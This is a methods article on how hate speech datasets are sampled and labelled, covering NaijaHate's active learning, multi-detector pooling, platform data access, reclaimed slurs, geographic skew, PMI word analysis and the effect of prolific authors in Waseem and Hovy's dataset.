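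The team considered more communities but kept the ones that Nigerian tweets mention most. "Tiv", the name of an ethnic group they left out, appears in only about 4 of every 100,000 tweets. But a sample of 100 million would still contain about 4,000 of these tweets, far more than enough to fill a quota of 50 for the Tiv.

The first training sample had three quotas:

| Tweets containing | Quota | Maximum |
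|---|---|---|
| A community name and a hate word | Up to 4 for each of 1,068 pairs | 4,272 |
| A fused word | Up to 50 for each of 5 words | 250 |
| A community name, with or without a hate word | 50 for each of 12 communities | 600 |

These quotas allowed for 5,122 tweets, but the sample contained only 1,607, so most pairs must have had fewer than four matches. A tweet with a rare pair was certain to enter the sample, while a tweet that contained "Muslim" but no hate word had at most about a 1 in 4,200 chance. The unweighted sample therefore can't show how Nigerians usually write about Muslims.

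The 50 tweets per community were meant to stop a detector from treating a community's name as a sign of hate.

After labelling, the researchers found that some communities had very few hateful tweets, so they merged the 12 into six categories: North, South, East, Muslims, women and other. A score for "other" would be hard to interpret because the category combines Christians and LGBTQ+ people, who have little in common as targets.

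Tonneau and colleagues then used active learning to collect another 2,500 training tweets:

1. They trained a detector on the 1,607 labelled tweets.
2. The detector scored and ranked the 100 million tweets in the training pool.
3. The researchers drew 100 tweets from five bands of the ranking. The top band held the 1,000 highest-scoring tweets, and the bottom one ended at rank 10 million.
4. They labelled these tweets, added them to the training data and repeated the process, for 25 rounds in all.

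In each round, the lowest-ranked 90% of tweets could not be selected. The first ten rounds also excluded every tweet without a community name. For most of the process, half of each round went to finding offensive tweets rather than hateful ones.

The researchers tested on their 30,000 random tweets and on a second set made up of the 200 or so highest-scoring tweets from each of ten detectors. The table compares the hateful tweets in all four samples. The last column shows how far apart the hateful tweets were in meaning, on average, measured using embeddings of whole tweets.

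| Sample | Hateful share | Hateful tweets with no search word | Average distance between hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word quotas | 33% | 7.5% | 0.139 |
| Active learning | 25% | 72.5% | 0.152 |
| High-scoring test tweets | 50% | 70.8% | 0.159 |
| Random | 0.16% | 93.8% | 0.172 |

Under the quota rules, every tweet in the first sample should have contained a search word, so the 7.5% without one presumably comes from differences in how the researchers matched words at the two stages. Active learning found far more hate without search words, closing about three-quarters of the gap between the quota and random samples on that measure, but only about two-fifths of the gap in average distance. The hateful tweets it found had new vocabulary but were still more alike than hateful tweets on Nigerian Twitter generally are.

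The more varied tweets were also better training data. Tonneau and colleagues cut the quota and active learning samples to the same size and mix of labels, then trained several models on each. On the random test tweets, the models trained on the active learning sample had consistently higher average precision, a score for how well a detector ranks hateful posts above others. The gain was largest for models previously trained on little African text. The quota sample was still needed because the active learning started from it. Tonneau and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample of that kind first and collecting the rest by active learning.

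The next table gives the average precision of some detectors on three kinds of test. The researchers pretrained NaijaXLM-T on their full collection of Nigerian tweets, while others had pretrained BERTweet and XLM-T on tweets.

| Detector | Labelled training data | Held-out posts from the training data | High-scoring tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | – | 60.3 | 3.1 |
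| Perspective, a Google moderation tool | Not public | – | 60.2 | 4.3 |
| XLM-T | HateXplain | 84.2 | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| XLM-T | NaijaHate | 79.0 | 84.5 | 22.5 |
| BERTweet | NaijaHate | 83.6 | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| NaijaXLM-T | NaijaHate | 83.4 | 89.3 | 33.7 |

All the scores on random tweets are low, partly because so few of those tweets are hateful. A random ranking would score only about 0.16. Training on Nigerian tweets still made a large difference. XLM-T scored 22.5 when trained on NaijaHate and 0.6 when trained on HateXplain. One reason for the gap is that the HateXplain version flagged a common Hausa greeting because part of it looks like an American antisemitic slur.

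The random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The result for GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, is also a poor guide to newer language models. The researchers asked it about each tweet five times and used the share of "hateful" answers as its score, so it could sort 30,000 tweets into only six levels.

Even the best detectors were too inaccurate to remove tweets automatically, but they could help human moderators. If moderators reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, about 9,200 a day, they would catch 60% of the hateful ones. About one in ten of the tweets they reviewed would be hateful. To catch 76%, they would have to review 10% of all tweets.

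### Pooling several detectors

Pooling comes from research on search engines, where nobody can read every document to find all the relevant ones. Researchers run many different search systems, combine what they return, and have people judge only those documents. Rahman and colleagues adapted the method to hate speech as follows:

1. They collected a random sample of tweets from May and June 2017. After removing retweets, duplicates, tweets with links and tweets in other languages, they had 13.6 million.
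2. They took five older hate speech datasets and five kinds of model, from simple word-based classifiers to BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained each kind of model on each dataset, which gave 25 detectors.
3. Every detector scored every tweet.
4. A tweet entered the pool of candidates if at least one detector scored it above a set threshold.
5. The researchers drew tweets at random from the candidates for labelling.

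The threshold controls the balance between annotation cost and the variety of hate speech in the dataset. When Rahman and colleagues labelled only the highest-scoring tweets, the hate speech they found was less varied. A lower threshold includes more tweets that are hard for the detectors to classify, along with more harmless ones.

In the final round of 4,999 tweets, 14.1% were hateful, compared with 5.0% in Founta and colleagues' dataset, 5.8% in Davidson and colleagues', and 31% in Waseem and Hovy's. Waseem and Hovy's higher percentage came with less variety, since a single user had written 96% of the racist tweets.

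Rahman and colleagues also report a "relative coverage" of 14.6% for their dataset, compared with 10.4% for Founta and colleagues' dataset. They describe this as the percentage of hateful posts that contain no known hate words, but their formula divides the number of hateful posts without such words by the number with them. Posts without known hate words make up 12.7% and 9.4% of all hateful posts in the two datasets. Datasets built only from keyword matches have a relative coverage of zero by definition.

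These shares are much lower than the 93.8% in Nigeria, but the word lists are very different. Rahman and colleagues counted any word from Hatebase or a dictionary of swear words. In their test set, 64% of the harmless tweets contained such a word. With a list that broad, few hateful tweets count as free of hate words, so we can't tell from the two studies whether pooling finds more varied hate than active learning does.

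Hate without listed words was also harder to detect. In the same test set, BERT detected 65 of 119 hateful tweets with a listed word and 4 of 15 without one. Fifteen tweets are too few for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that the pool contained so little of this kind of hate because the detectors that filled it had the same weakness.

Pooling misses any hateful tweet that all 25 detectors scored below the threshold, and weighting can't correct for this because the tweet had no chance of selection. The detectors were also not fully independent, because the five trained on the same dataset shared its gaps. Rahman and colleagues mention that Waseem and Hovy's dataset includes sexism about sport, and that another of the five datasets covers the 2020 US election. Detectors trained on these are likely to favour the same topics. The remedy is to add more varied detectors and to label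 a random sample of the tweets below the threshold, as the HASOC organisers did with tweets that their detector hadn't flagged.

Pooling is also impossible in languages that have no earlier datasets. Active learning needs only a few labelled examples to start. Rahman and colleagues simulated it on the tweets they had already labelled, starting from five hateful and five harmless ones. After going through half the set, it had found about 80% of the hateful tweets, whereas a random order would have found about 50%. The simulation was easier than real use because pooling had already raised the share of hateful tweets to one in seven.

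### Getting posts in 2026

Many of these designs date from a time when researchers could download tweets in bulk for free. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter (now X) withdrew its free interface for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

X now charges for API access by use instead of a flat monthly fee (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Czuryszkiewicz (2026), writing for a company that sells social media software, gives the price as $0.005 per post read, with a limit of 3 million posts per billing cycle. Prices can differ between recent posts and the full archive, according to X's *How billing works*.

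This pricing favours keyword search. At $0.005 a post, it would cost $1.50 to read the 300 matches for "Jain" in the previous section's example, but $5,000 to read the whole pool of a million posts. Rahman and colleagues' pool of 13.6 million would cost $68,000 and take five billing cycles. A random sample of 30,000 posts, as in NaijaHate, would cost only $150, much less than labelling it. But a random sample is difficult to draw, because a search returns only posts that match a query.

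The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to public data for studying risks to society in the EU. The Commission added Reddit to the list of such platforms in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). But some platforms have refused applications by reading the law narrowly (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *Platforms' Research API Data Access*). A project on hate in Kenya or Nigeria might not qualify.

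X's compliance is still in doubt. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) explains that the European Commission fined the company €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failures in researcher access. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failures and gave it six months to do so. *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (MLex, 2026) reports that a board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall.

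Researchers who do get access may receive an incomplete pool of posts. Bekavac and Mayer set up test accounts on Instagram and TikTok, recorded more than 4,000 public posts recommended to them, and found that up to about half were missing from the platforms' official research interfaces. The accounts mostly followed election news, and both companies have since changed what they provide, so the missing share may be different today for posts about social groups. But any post that the interface omits has an inclusion probability of zero under any sampling design.

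According to *TikTok's Research API* (2025), TikTok requires non-academic researchers to work inside its own computing environment, where it can monitor what they do and its staff check larger queries by hand.

Other sources remain more open. Koch and colleagues collected 1.7 billion comments through YouTube's public interface between May 2025 and February 2026. The HASOC organisers used tweets from the Internet Archive, which are free but don't show how people write now.

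Search ranking can distort a sample even when access is good. If a platform finds 10,000 matches but returns only the 500 it ranks as most relevant, the other 9,500 cannot be selected, and the 500 will probably include too many popular posts. Sorting by date instead fills the sample with posts about that day's news. A team can reduce both problems by dividing its period into short intervals, choosing some at random, and collecting every match in each. If an interval reaches the platform's limit, the team should split it into shorter ones and search again.

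## Speech and places that a term list misses

A term list finds posts that name a group but misses posts that are about the group without naming it. People tend to name a group when they discuss it as a category, in news, politics or an argument. A Muslim who posts about breaking the fast with the neighbours may mention Ramadan and lentil soup but not the word "Muslim". Someone attacking Muslims may also leave the word out if readers already know who "they" refers to.

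*Antisemitic Discourse in German-Language Tweets Prior to October 7, 2023* examined random samples of more than 8,000 tweets that contained "Juden" (Jews) or "Israel". Most of the tweets concerned past or present antisemitism, and the everyday life of Jews and Israelis was a minor topic. German Jews presumably tweet about ordinary things as often as anyone else, but they have little reason to use the word "Juden" in those tweets.

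### Hate without an insult or a name

Implicit hate uses no slur or insult, and sometimes it doesn't name a group. A list of identity terms can still find posts that name the group, such as a tweet claiming that Muslims bungle everything they try, but it can't find a post that refers to its target only as "they" or by a code word.

*Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) examines implicit hate in 798 tweets from Zampieri and colleagues' dataset that earlier labellers had judged abusive but free of slurs and swearing. Five annotators found that 395 of the tweets attacked an identity group, which in this study includes political parties and professions. Of these, 350 named the group, 25 referred to it indirectly, and 20 have neither label.

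Identity terms would catch less implicit hate than these figures suggest. Zampieri and colleagues collected the tweets by keyword, half of them with political words such as "liberals", so a tweet that named nobody was less likely to be in the dataset. Parent and colleagues also counted "libtard" and "FemiNazis" as naming the group, although a search for the whole words "liberals" and "feminists" would miss both. Nearly all the hateful tweets in the random Nigerian sample described earlier contained no search word.

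Some posts refer to groups by indirect names, such as "snowflake" for liberals and "illegals" for immigrants. A team can add these words to its list once it knows them, but "snowflake" also matches posts about the weather, and the list will still miss terms that people start using later.

Another approach is to select posts by who wrote them instead of by the words they contain. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, sampled posts by users of the white nationalist website Stormfront and by a network of far-right Twitter users, and compared them with ordinary Reddit comments (ADL, 2022). It found that platforms often missed conspiracy theories about Jewish power and "white genocide", and left up politely worded defamation. This method can find hate speech that contains no listed term, but only from committed extremists.

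### What one sentence pattern teaches a detector

Researchers can also search for a type of sentence. An earlier team collected tweets in which a group's name was the subject of a negative verb, as in "Gay people are diluting any sanctity." The search covered gay people, lesbians, Jews, Muslims and women, and used no slurs. It worked well for finding implicit hate, since 57% of the dataset was abusive.

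Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, tested whether detectors trained on these tweets could recognise hate phrased in other ways. They trained three simple kinds of classifier on the patterned tweets, then tested them on other tweets from the same dataset and on their own set of 798 tweets with no fixed pattern. The scores below are the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for the rest, so random guessing would score about 50.

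| Test | Support vector machine | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned tweets | 74.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| Varied tweets | 53.2 | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| Varied tweets, only groups in the training data | 58.3 | 52.4 | 65.3 |
| Varied tweets, only other groups | 52.3 | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| Varied tweets, after training on a fifth of them | 64.5 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

Very little of the three classifiers' performance transferred to the varied tweets, where two of them did hardly better than guessing. Unfamiliar groups explain only a small part of the drop. Adding about 160 varied tweets to the training data restored most of the lost performance for two of the three.

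Parent and colleagues attribute the drop to the sentence pattern, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. In the patterned data, the posts that aren't identity hate are harmless, while in the varied data nearly all of them are other kinds of abuse. When the researchers replaced those with harmless tweets, one classifier improved by about a point and the other two got worse, so this difference doesn't explain the drop. But many of the varied tweets are about American politics, and the extra 160 may have taught the classifiers which political names to look for. The experiment shows that data from one narrow search transferred badly, but not how much of the drop came from the sentence pattern.

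A team that searches by sentence pattern should therefore use several patterns. For example, it could add patterns for sentences where the group is the object ("sick of Muslims"), sentences where the group's name modifies another noun ("Muslim invasion"), and questions.

### Replies that depend on the thread

Some of the tweets that most divided Parent and colleagues' annotators were replies. One congratulated somebody on "Great Gun Control!" and a steady hand. The annotators could not see the tweet it answered. At least one thought the reply was harmless, at least one thought it abused a group, and at least one thought it was another kind of abuse.

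Jikeli, Karali and colleagues (2023), in *Antisemitic Messages?*, reduced this problem by having annotators read tweets live on Twitter, with their images and links, and open the thread when they were unsure. But annotators can't read deleted tweets this way.

People can read the thread to judge a reply, but a term search still misses replies that contain no identity term, such as "Send them all back" posted under a news story about refugees. To collect such replies, a team has to find posts that match its list and then sample the replies to them, whether or not those replies contain a listed term. It should draw a fixed number from each thread, because otherwise one post with 2,000 replies would outweigh a hundred posts with ten each. It also needs to record how many replies each thread had so that it can calculate sampling weights.

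### Neutral words and slurs compared

Jikeli and colleagues used the same definition of antisemitism to label tweets from searches for two neutral words and two slurs. The table gives counts from a later version of their dataset, *Antisemitism on Twitter* (2024), from the Institute for the Study of Contemporary Antisemitism.

| Search word | Tweets | Antisemitic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jews" | 6,365 | 725 | 11% |
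| "Israel" | 4,134 | 664 | 16% |
| A long-established slur for Jews | 283 | 97 | 34% |
| "ZioNazi" and words that begin with it | 529 | 467 | 88% |

The two slurs gave very different results. Many of the tweets containing the older one objected to its use. The 88% for "ZioNazi" depends partly on the definition of antisemitism, which comes from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance. That definition includes comparisons between Israeli policy and the Nazis as an example. The word comes close to meeting it by itself, so a team with a different definition might find a much lower share.

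Searching for slurs is an efficient way to collect antisemitic tweets, but most antisemitic tweets don't contain a slur. Tweets found with slurs make up 7% of the dataset and 29% of its antisemitic tweets, but they were a much smaller share of the antisemitism on Twitter. According to Jikeli and colleagues, millions of tweets a year contained "Jews" or "Israel", compared with a few tens of thousands containing the slurs. If two million tweets contained a neutral word and 11% were antisemitic, that would be 220,000 antisemitic tweets. Even if 50,000 contained a slur and 88% of those were antisemitic, that would be 44,000.

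The share of tweets containing a neutral word that are antisemitic also varies. For "Jews", it was 19.6% in May to August 2021, a period that included fighting between Israel and Hamas, and 5.6% in the following four months. In *A German Language Labeled Dataset of Tweets* (2023), which used the same definition of antisemitism, only 4% of 8,048 German-language tweets containing "Juden" or "Israel" were antisemitic.

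### Counter-speech, news and self-description

Searches for neutral words also return counter-speech, meaning posts that object to hate. For the Institute for the Study of Contemporary Antisemitism's *Hate Speech and Bias against Asians, Blacks, Jews, Latines, and Muslims* (2023), students labelled random samples of tweets that contained a plural name for one of five groups. The table gives the results from the first class of students. Nearly all the tweets they labelled were from 2020 and 2021.

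| Search word | Tweets | Biased against the group | Calling out bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 1,180 | 39 | 370 |
| "Blacks" | 1,160 | 101 | 334 |
| "Jews" | 1,189 | 83 | 220 |
| "Latinos" | 1,169 | 29 | 181 |
| "Muslims" | 1,182 | 105 | 260 |

For every group, at least twice as many tweets called out bias as expressed it, and for Asians the ratio was more than nine to one. These ratios depend on the labellers and the rules. A tweet counted as biased only if 75% of the students agreed, and a second class found fewer biased tweets about Asians, Latinos and Muslims when it labelled the same tweets from 2021. But even if the true number of biased tweets about Asians were three times as high, tweets calling out bias would still outnumber them by about three to one.

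A slur search finds posts that object to hate speech only if they quote a slur. It also misses nearly all news, because reporters usually use a group's neutral name. The harmless posts in a slur sample are therefore mostly quotations, reclaimed uses and unrelated meanings of the word. A team that tests a detector on these posts won't learn how it classifies a news report on a mosque or a gay couple's post about their wedding.

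A search for plural names misses many posts in which people describe themselves or their relatives, because they usually use the singular, as in "I'm Asian" or "as a Black woman". Few Black people call themselves "Blacks". A team can find more of these posts by searching for singular forms and for phrases such as "I'm Jewish", "as a Muslim" and "my autistic son". These searches still favour people who are making a point about their identity. Posts about ordinary life that never name the group are easier to find in forums that its members use.

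### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur among themselves with affection or pride. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied this with 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. Twenty-one people labelled the posts, each working on a slur for their own group. They judged whether each use was reclaimed, assuming the writer belonged to the group, and whether it was derogatory, assuming nothing about the writer. They also decided whether a moderation system should report the post, first if the writer was a member of the group and then if not.

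The readers often disagreed. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. On the type of reclamation, if any, alpha was 0.05 for the n-word, 0.07 for the f-word and 0.18 for the b-word. On whether the use was derogatory, it was somewhat higher, at 0.19, 0.27 and 0.33 for the same three words. One reader took a tweet about people wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. Some posts weren't about people, because the b-word can mean a dog and the f-word a cigarette.

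The researchers also compared the labels with scores from Google's Perspective tool. For posts with the n-word, Perspective's score differed by 0.14 on average from the share of labellers who would report the post if an outsider had written it, but by 0.42 from the share who would report it if a Black person had.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, then tested eight other systems on the same posts. Four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four were general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat). They used Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement, to compare each system's labels with the majority view of the human labellers. For the three slurs combined, kappa ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system, and the best, Llama 3, reached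 only 0.04. WildGuard, which was designed for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some systems and made others worse.

These results are weaker evidence against the models than they look. The labellers agreed no better than chance on whether the n-word was reclaimed, so even a very good model would struggle to match their majority view. Chance and Chang also treated every use that labellers didn't consider reclaimed as derogatory, so a British post about cigarettes would count as derogatory. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

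The two studies also show how much the answer depends on who is speaking. When labellers assumed that the writer belonged to the group, a majority of them judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses. But when they made no assumption about the writer, about 59% of their answers to the other question were "derogatory".

The choice of posts may also have affected the comparison between slurs. Of the 300 posts, 146 came from Twitter and 141 from DynaHate, a collection of entries that people wrote to fool detectors. DynaHate supplied 65 of the posts with the b-word but 32 of those with the f-word, so any difference between these two slurs may partly reflect the difference between invented and real posts. The researchers also chose posts that another detector had scored as either very toxic or not toxic, which left out those in between.

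*Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026), a paper for a competition on recognising reclaimed slurs, argues that detectors trained mostly on outsiders' posts treat the slur itself as hate and overlook how members of the targeted group use it. Adding more outsiders' posts that contain the slur won't fix this. A team should look for each slur in at least three settings: conversations among members, hostile posts by outsiders, and discussions of the word. It should keep each post's thread and anything the writer has publicly said about belonging to the group. Because members disagree, several of them should label each post, and the team should publish every label, not just the majority one.

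### One word list for many countries

Researchers often build a dataset for a whole language, although people in dozens of countries may speak it. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) investigated where the posts in such datasets came from. They obtained tweet IDs for 19 datasets in English, Arabic and Spanish, and used them to look up the users' locations on Twitter. If a tweet had map coordinates, they took the country from those. Otherwise they ran the location in the user's profile through Google's geocoding service, which turns place names into map locations. They checked 50 profiles per language that the service had located, and it had chosen the right country for 92% to 96% of them.

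| | English | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter datasets with tweet numbers | 9 of 15 | 6 of 11 | 4 of 6 |
| Tweets located | 50,116 | 247,408 | 13,273 |
| Share of all posts in the surveyed datasets | 8% | 52% | 27% |
| Main over-represented countries | US, UK | Jordan | Chile, Spain |
| Under-represented countries | India, Nigeria, Pakistan | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru |
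| Correlation with Twitter's users by country | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

They judged over- and under-representation against both the number of people who speak the language and the number who use it on Facebook and Instagram. One Arabic dataset, whose creators looked for users in Jordan's main cities, has 403,688 tweets, or 84% of all the labelled Arabic posts, although Jordan has about 3% of the world's Arabic speakers. A dataset collected with Chilean search words supplies 20% of the Spanish posts, while Chile has about 4% of Spanish speakers.

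Those two teams chose their countries deliberately. Teams that built English datasets almost never mentioned a country, and they got mostly American and British tweets. Countries with more English-speaking Twitter users also supplied more of the authors in the datasets (a correlation of 0.99), so much of the imbalance comes from Twitter itself. But a country's share of the authors can still differ from its share of English-speaking Twitter users, and Tonneau and colleagues found large gaps between the two. The English results are the least certain because they cover only 8% of the posts.

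A word list can add to the platform's imbalance when it matches a larger share of the relevant posts from some countries than from others. In the invented example below, an English list written by Americans matches 60% of the relevant American posts but only 20% of the Nigerian ones, because it lacks names such as "Fulani".

| Country | Relevant posts | Share of pool | Recall | Posts found | Share of sample |
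|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 600,000 | 60% | 60% | 360,000 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | 200,000 | 20% | 50% | 100,000 | 20% |
| Nigeria | 200,000 | 20% | 20% | 40,000 | 8% |

The list's overall recall is 50%, which hides the problem, so a team needs to estimate recall for each country separately.

The same word can also mean different things in different places. Tonneau and colleagues give the example of "Paki", a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a slur in Britain. Labellers from a different country can easily misjudge posts with such words, and readers can rarely check for this. None of the English datasets of real posts gave the origin of both the posts and the labellers. In Founta and colleagues' dataset of English tweets, 48% of the labellers were from Venezuela.

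Tonneau and colleagues recommend using search words specific to a place, or restricting the search to users there, and hiring labellers from the same place. Restricting by location misses many posts, because only 1% to 2% of tweets have coordinates and many users give no usable location. People who state where they live may also write differently from those who don't. A local word list avoids both problems, but it will still match some posts from elsewhere.

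### A grid of groups and settings

A team can check for most of these gaps by counting its labelled posts by group and setting. The grid below is for an invented dataset with 300 posts about each of four groups.

| Group | Attack | Self-description | Counter-speech | News | Reclaimed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 30 | 20 | 70 | 180 | 0 |
| Black people | 30 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Gay people | 30 | 90 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
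| Disabled people | 6 | 24 | 10 | 260 | 0 |

The groups have equal totals but very different mixes of settings. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of news posts, 10% of self-descriptions, 20% of counter-speech and 50% of reclaimed uses, whichever group they are about. Its false positive rate would be 23% for posts about gay people and 3% for posts about disabled people, even though its error rate within each setting is the same for both groups. A team should therefore compare groups within a column, or give every group the same mix of settings.

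The zero for Muslims under reclaimed use may be correct if no slur for them is widely reclaimed. The zero for disabled people is more suspicious, because some disabled activists have reclaimed "crip", and the term list may not include it. The six attacks on disabled people are too few to measure how much hate a detector misses. For each low number, the team should run an extra search for that kind of post, for instance with the phrase "as a disabled person" or in a disability forum, and record which posts came from it.

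Each post should go in one column, according to what its writer is doing. A tweet that quotes a slur to condemn it belongs under counter-speech, and a report of an attack on a mosque belongs under news. Posts that fit no other column need a separate one. If the dataset covers several countries, each country needs its own grid, because the row for gay people could be full even if every post in it were American. An outsider can fill in a rough version by reading 100 randomly chosen posts about each group.

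## Checking the sample for skewed topics, authors and labels

A dataset can cover every group and setting and still contain unintended patterns. If most of its posts about football are sexist, a detector trained on them will treat football as a sign of sexism. Testing it on held-out posts from the same dataset won't expose the mistake, because they share the pattern. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this argument about detectors of fake news and sarcasm, and it applies equally to hate speech.

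### How football came to predict abuse

The best-documented case is the dataset from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016). Waseem and Hovy first searched Twitter by hand for slurs and other terms about minorities, and noted which words often appeared in hateful tweets and which accounts posted many of them. They then collected 136,052 tweets over two months and labelled 16,914 of them, 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and the rest as neither.

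"Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?" used 17 search terms, including "immigrant", the n-word, "feminazi", "victim card" and "MKR", short for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. The only terms that named Muslims or Arabs were "islam terrorism" and "arab terror", which few people use in a friendly post.

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) trained the same simple classifier on Waseem and Hovy's dataset, counting both sexist and racist tweets as abusive, and on five other datasets. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and non-abusive posts. The classifier scored 80.5 on Waseem and Hovy's dataset, even though only 44% of its abusive tweets contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words, which should have made them hard to detect. It scored 71.8 and 70.4 on the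 other two datasets that relied on topic or keyword searches.

To find out why, Wiegand and colleagues listed the words most strongly associated with abuse. In Founta and colleagues' mostly random sample, the top ten were all insults, slurs and swear words. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, the top ten included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because many of the tweets were complaints about women commentating on football.

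They then ran the trained classifier on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 350 (70%) as abusive, but at most 25 (5%) were, so at least 325 of the flags were wrong.

None of the 17 search terms is about sport. The football tweets may have come mainly from a few prolific accounts. If so, checking the search terms alone would not have revealed the problem in advance.

Wiegand and colleagues also deleted some of these words from the dataset and retrained the classifier to measure how much it relied on them. Its score fell from 80.5 to 76.3 without the 17 search terms, and from 80.5 to 74.7 without 25 topic words that they judged irrelevant to abuse, such as "football". These 25 words are about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

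The second result is better evidence of a skewed sample, because "football" and "announcer" are not signs of abuse anywhere else. The search terms include a racial slur and "feminazi", which are real signs of abuse, so some of the 4.2-point drop would be expected in any dataset. The 5.8-point drop probably understates the problem, because Wiegand and colleagues looked for topic words only among the 100 most strongly associated words.

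### Pointwise mutual information

Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words by pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For a word *w* and a label *c*,

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log₂ [ *p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) × *p*(*c*)) ]

Here *p*(*w*, *c*) is the share of posts that contain the word and have the label, *p*(*w*) is the share that contain the word, and *p*(*c*) is the share that have the label. PMI is 0 if the word and the label are unrelated, and 1 if they occur together twice as often as they would by chance.

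An older dataset by Warner and Hirschberg has 3,438 posts, of which 14.3% are abusive. Wiegand and colleagues found that almost 80% of its 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. If each mention is in a separate post, about 205 of the 256 posts are abusive, and the calculation is as follows:

- *p*(*w*, *c*) = 205 / 3,438 = 0.060
- *p*(*w*) = 256 / 3,438 = 0.074
- *p*(*c*) = 0.143
- PMI = log₂ [ 0.060 / (0.074 × 0.143) ] ≈ 2.5

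A post with "Jew" is therefore about 5.6 times as likely to be abusive as the average post in the dataset. By comparison, 11% of the tweets that Jikeli and colleagues found by searching for "Jews" were antisemitic. The two datasets have different sources and definitions, and hostile writers may prefer the singular. Even so, a detector trained on Warner and Hirschberg's posts would associate the word with abuse much more strongly than is warranted for most tweets about Jews.

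PMI exaggerates the importance of rare words. In the same dataset, a word that appeared in only two posts, both abusive, would have a PMI of 2.8 and rank above "Jew". A team should therefore set a minimum count. The highest possible PMI also depends on the share of posts with the label. It is 2.8 when 14.3% of posts are abusive but only 1.5 when 35.3% are, as in the copy of Waseem and Hovy's dataset that Wiegand and colleagues used. PMI values from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

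Small choices can change the list almost completely. Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, also ranked the words in Waseem and Hovy's dataset by PMI, but separately for sexism and racism. Their top ten for sexism included "women", "kat" (a contestant on the cooking show), "girls" and "like". Across both lists, only "sexist" also appears in Wiegand and colleagues' top ten. Separating the labels explains part of the difference, but the words in the newer lists are also much more common, which suggests that the two papers treated rare words differently. A PMI list is hard to interpret unless its makers state the minimum count and any weighting.

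PMI also doesn't show whether a predictive word is useful or misleading. "Hollywood" and "CBS" were among the most predictive words in Warner and Hirschberg's dataset because antisemitic posts claimed that Jews control the media. A person has to decide whether such a word would still indicate hate in other posts.

### When a few accounts write most of the hate

A word can also appear to predict hate because one person uses it often. Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts wrote over 70% of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and one wrote 99% of the racist ones. Waseem and Hovy had reported that 613 users sent the sexist tweets and nine sent the racist ones, but not how unevenly the tweets were divided among them.

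The exact shares depend on the copy of the dataset. The two accounts posted 2,268 of the original 3,383 sexist tweets, or 67%. The 96% share mentioned earlier for the racist account comes from a copy downloaded in late 2018, after some tweets had disappeared.

One way to summarise such concentration is the effective number of authors, which economists and political scientists use in similar forms for firms and parties. If author *i* wrote a share *sᵢ* of the posts with a given label,

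effective number of authors = 1 / Σ *sᵢ*²

If ten authors each wrote a tenth of the posts, the effective number of authors is 10. In the original dataset, 613 people wrote the sexist tweets, but the effective number of authors is about 4 for those tweets and about 1 for the racist tweets.

In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) calculated that a program could reach an F1 of 87 on this dataset just by recognising the most prolific sexist account and the most prolific racist one, and labelling everyone else's tweets harmless. They also examined two published detectors that had macro F1 scores of 93 and 94. Both had used test tweets during training, and correcting this lowered the scores to 73 and 80.

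When Arango and colleagues also made sure that no user had tweets in both the training and test sets, the scores fell to 44 and 35. These last scores are for a simpler task, telling hateful tweets from the rest, on which guessing would score about 50. But splitting the data by user also separates the topics those users wrote about, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the detectors had learned about writing style and how much about football or Islam.

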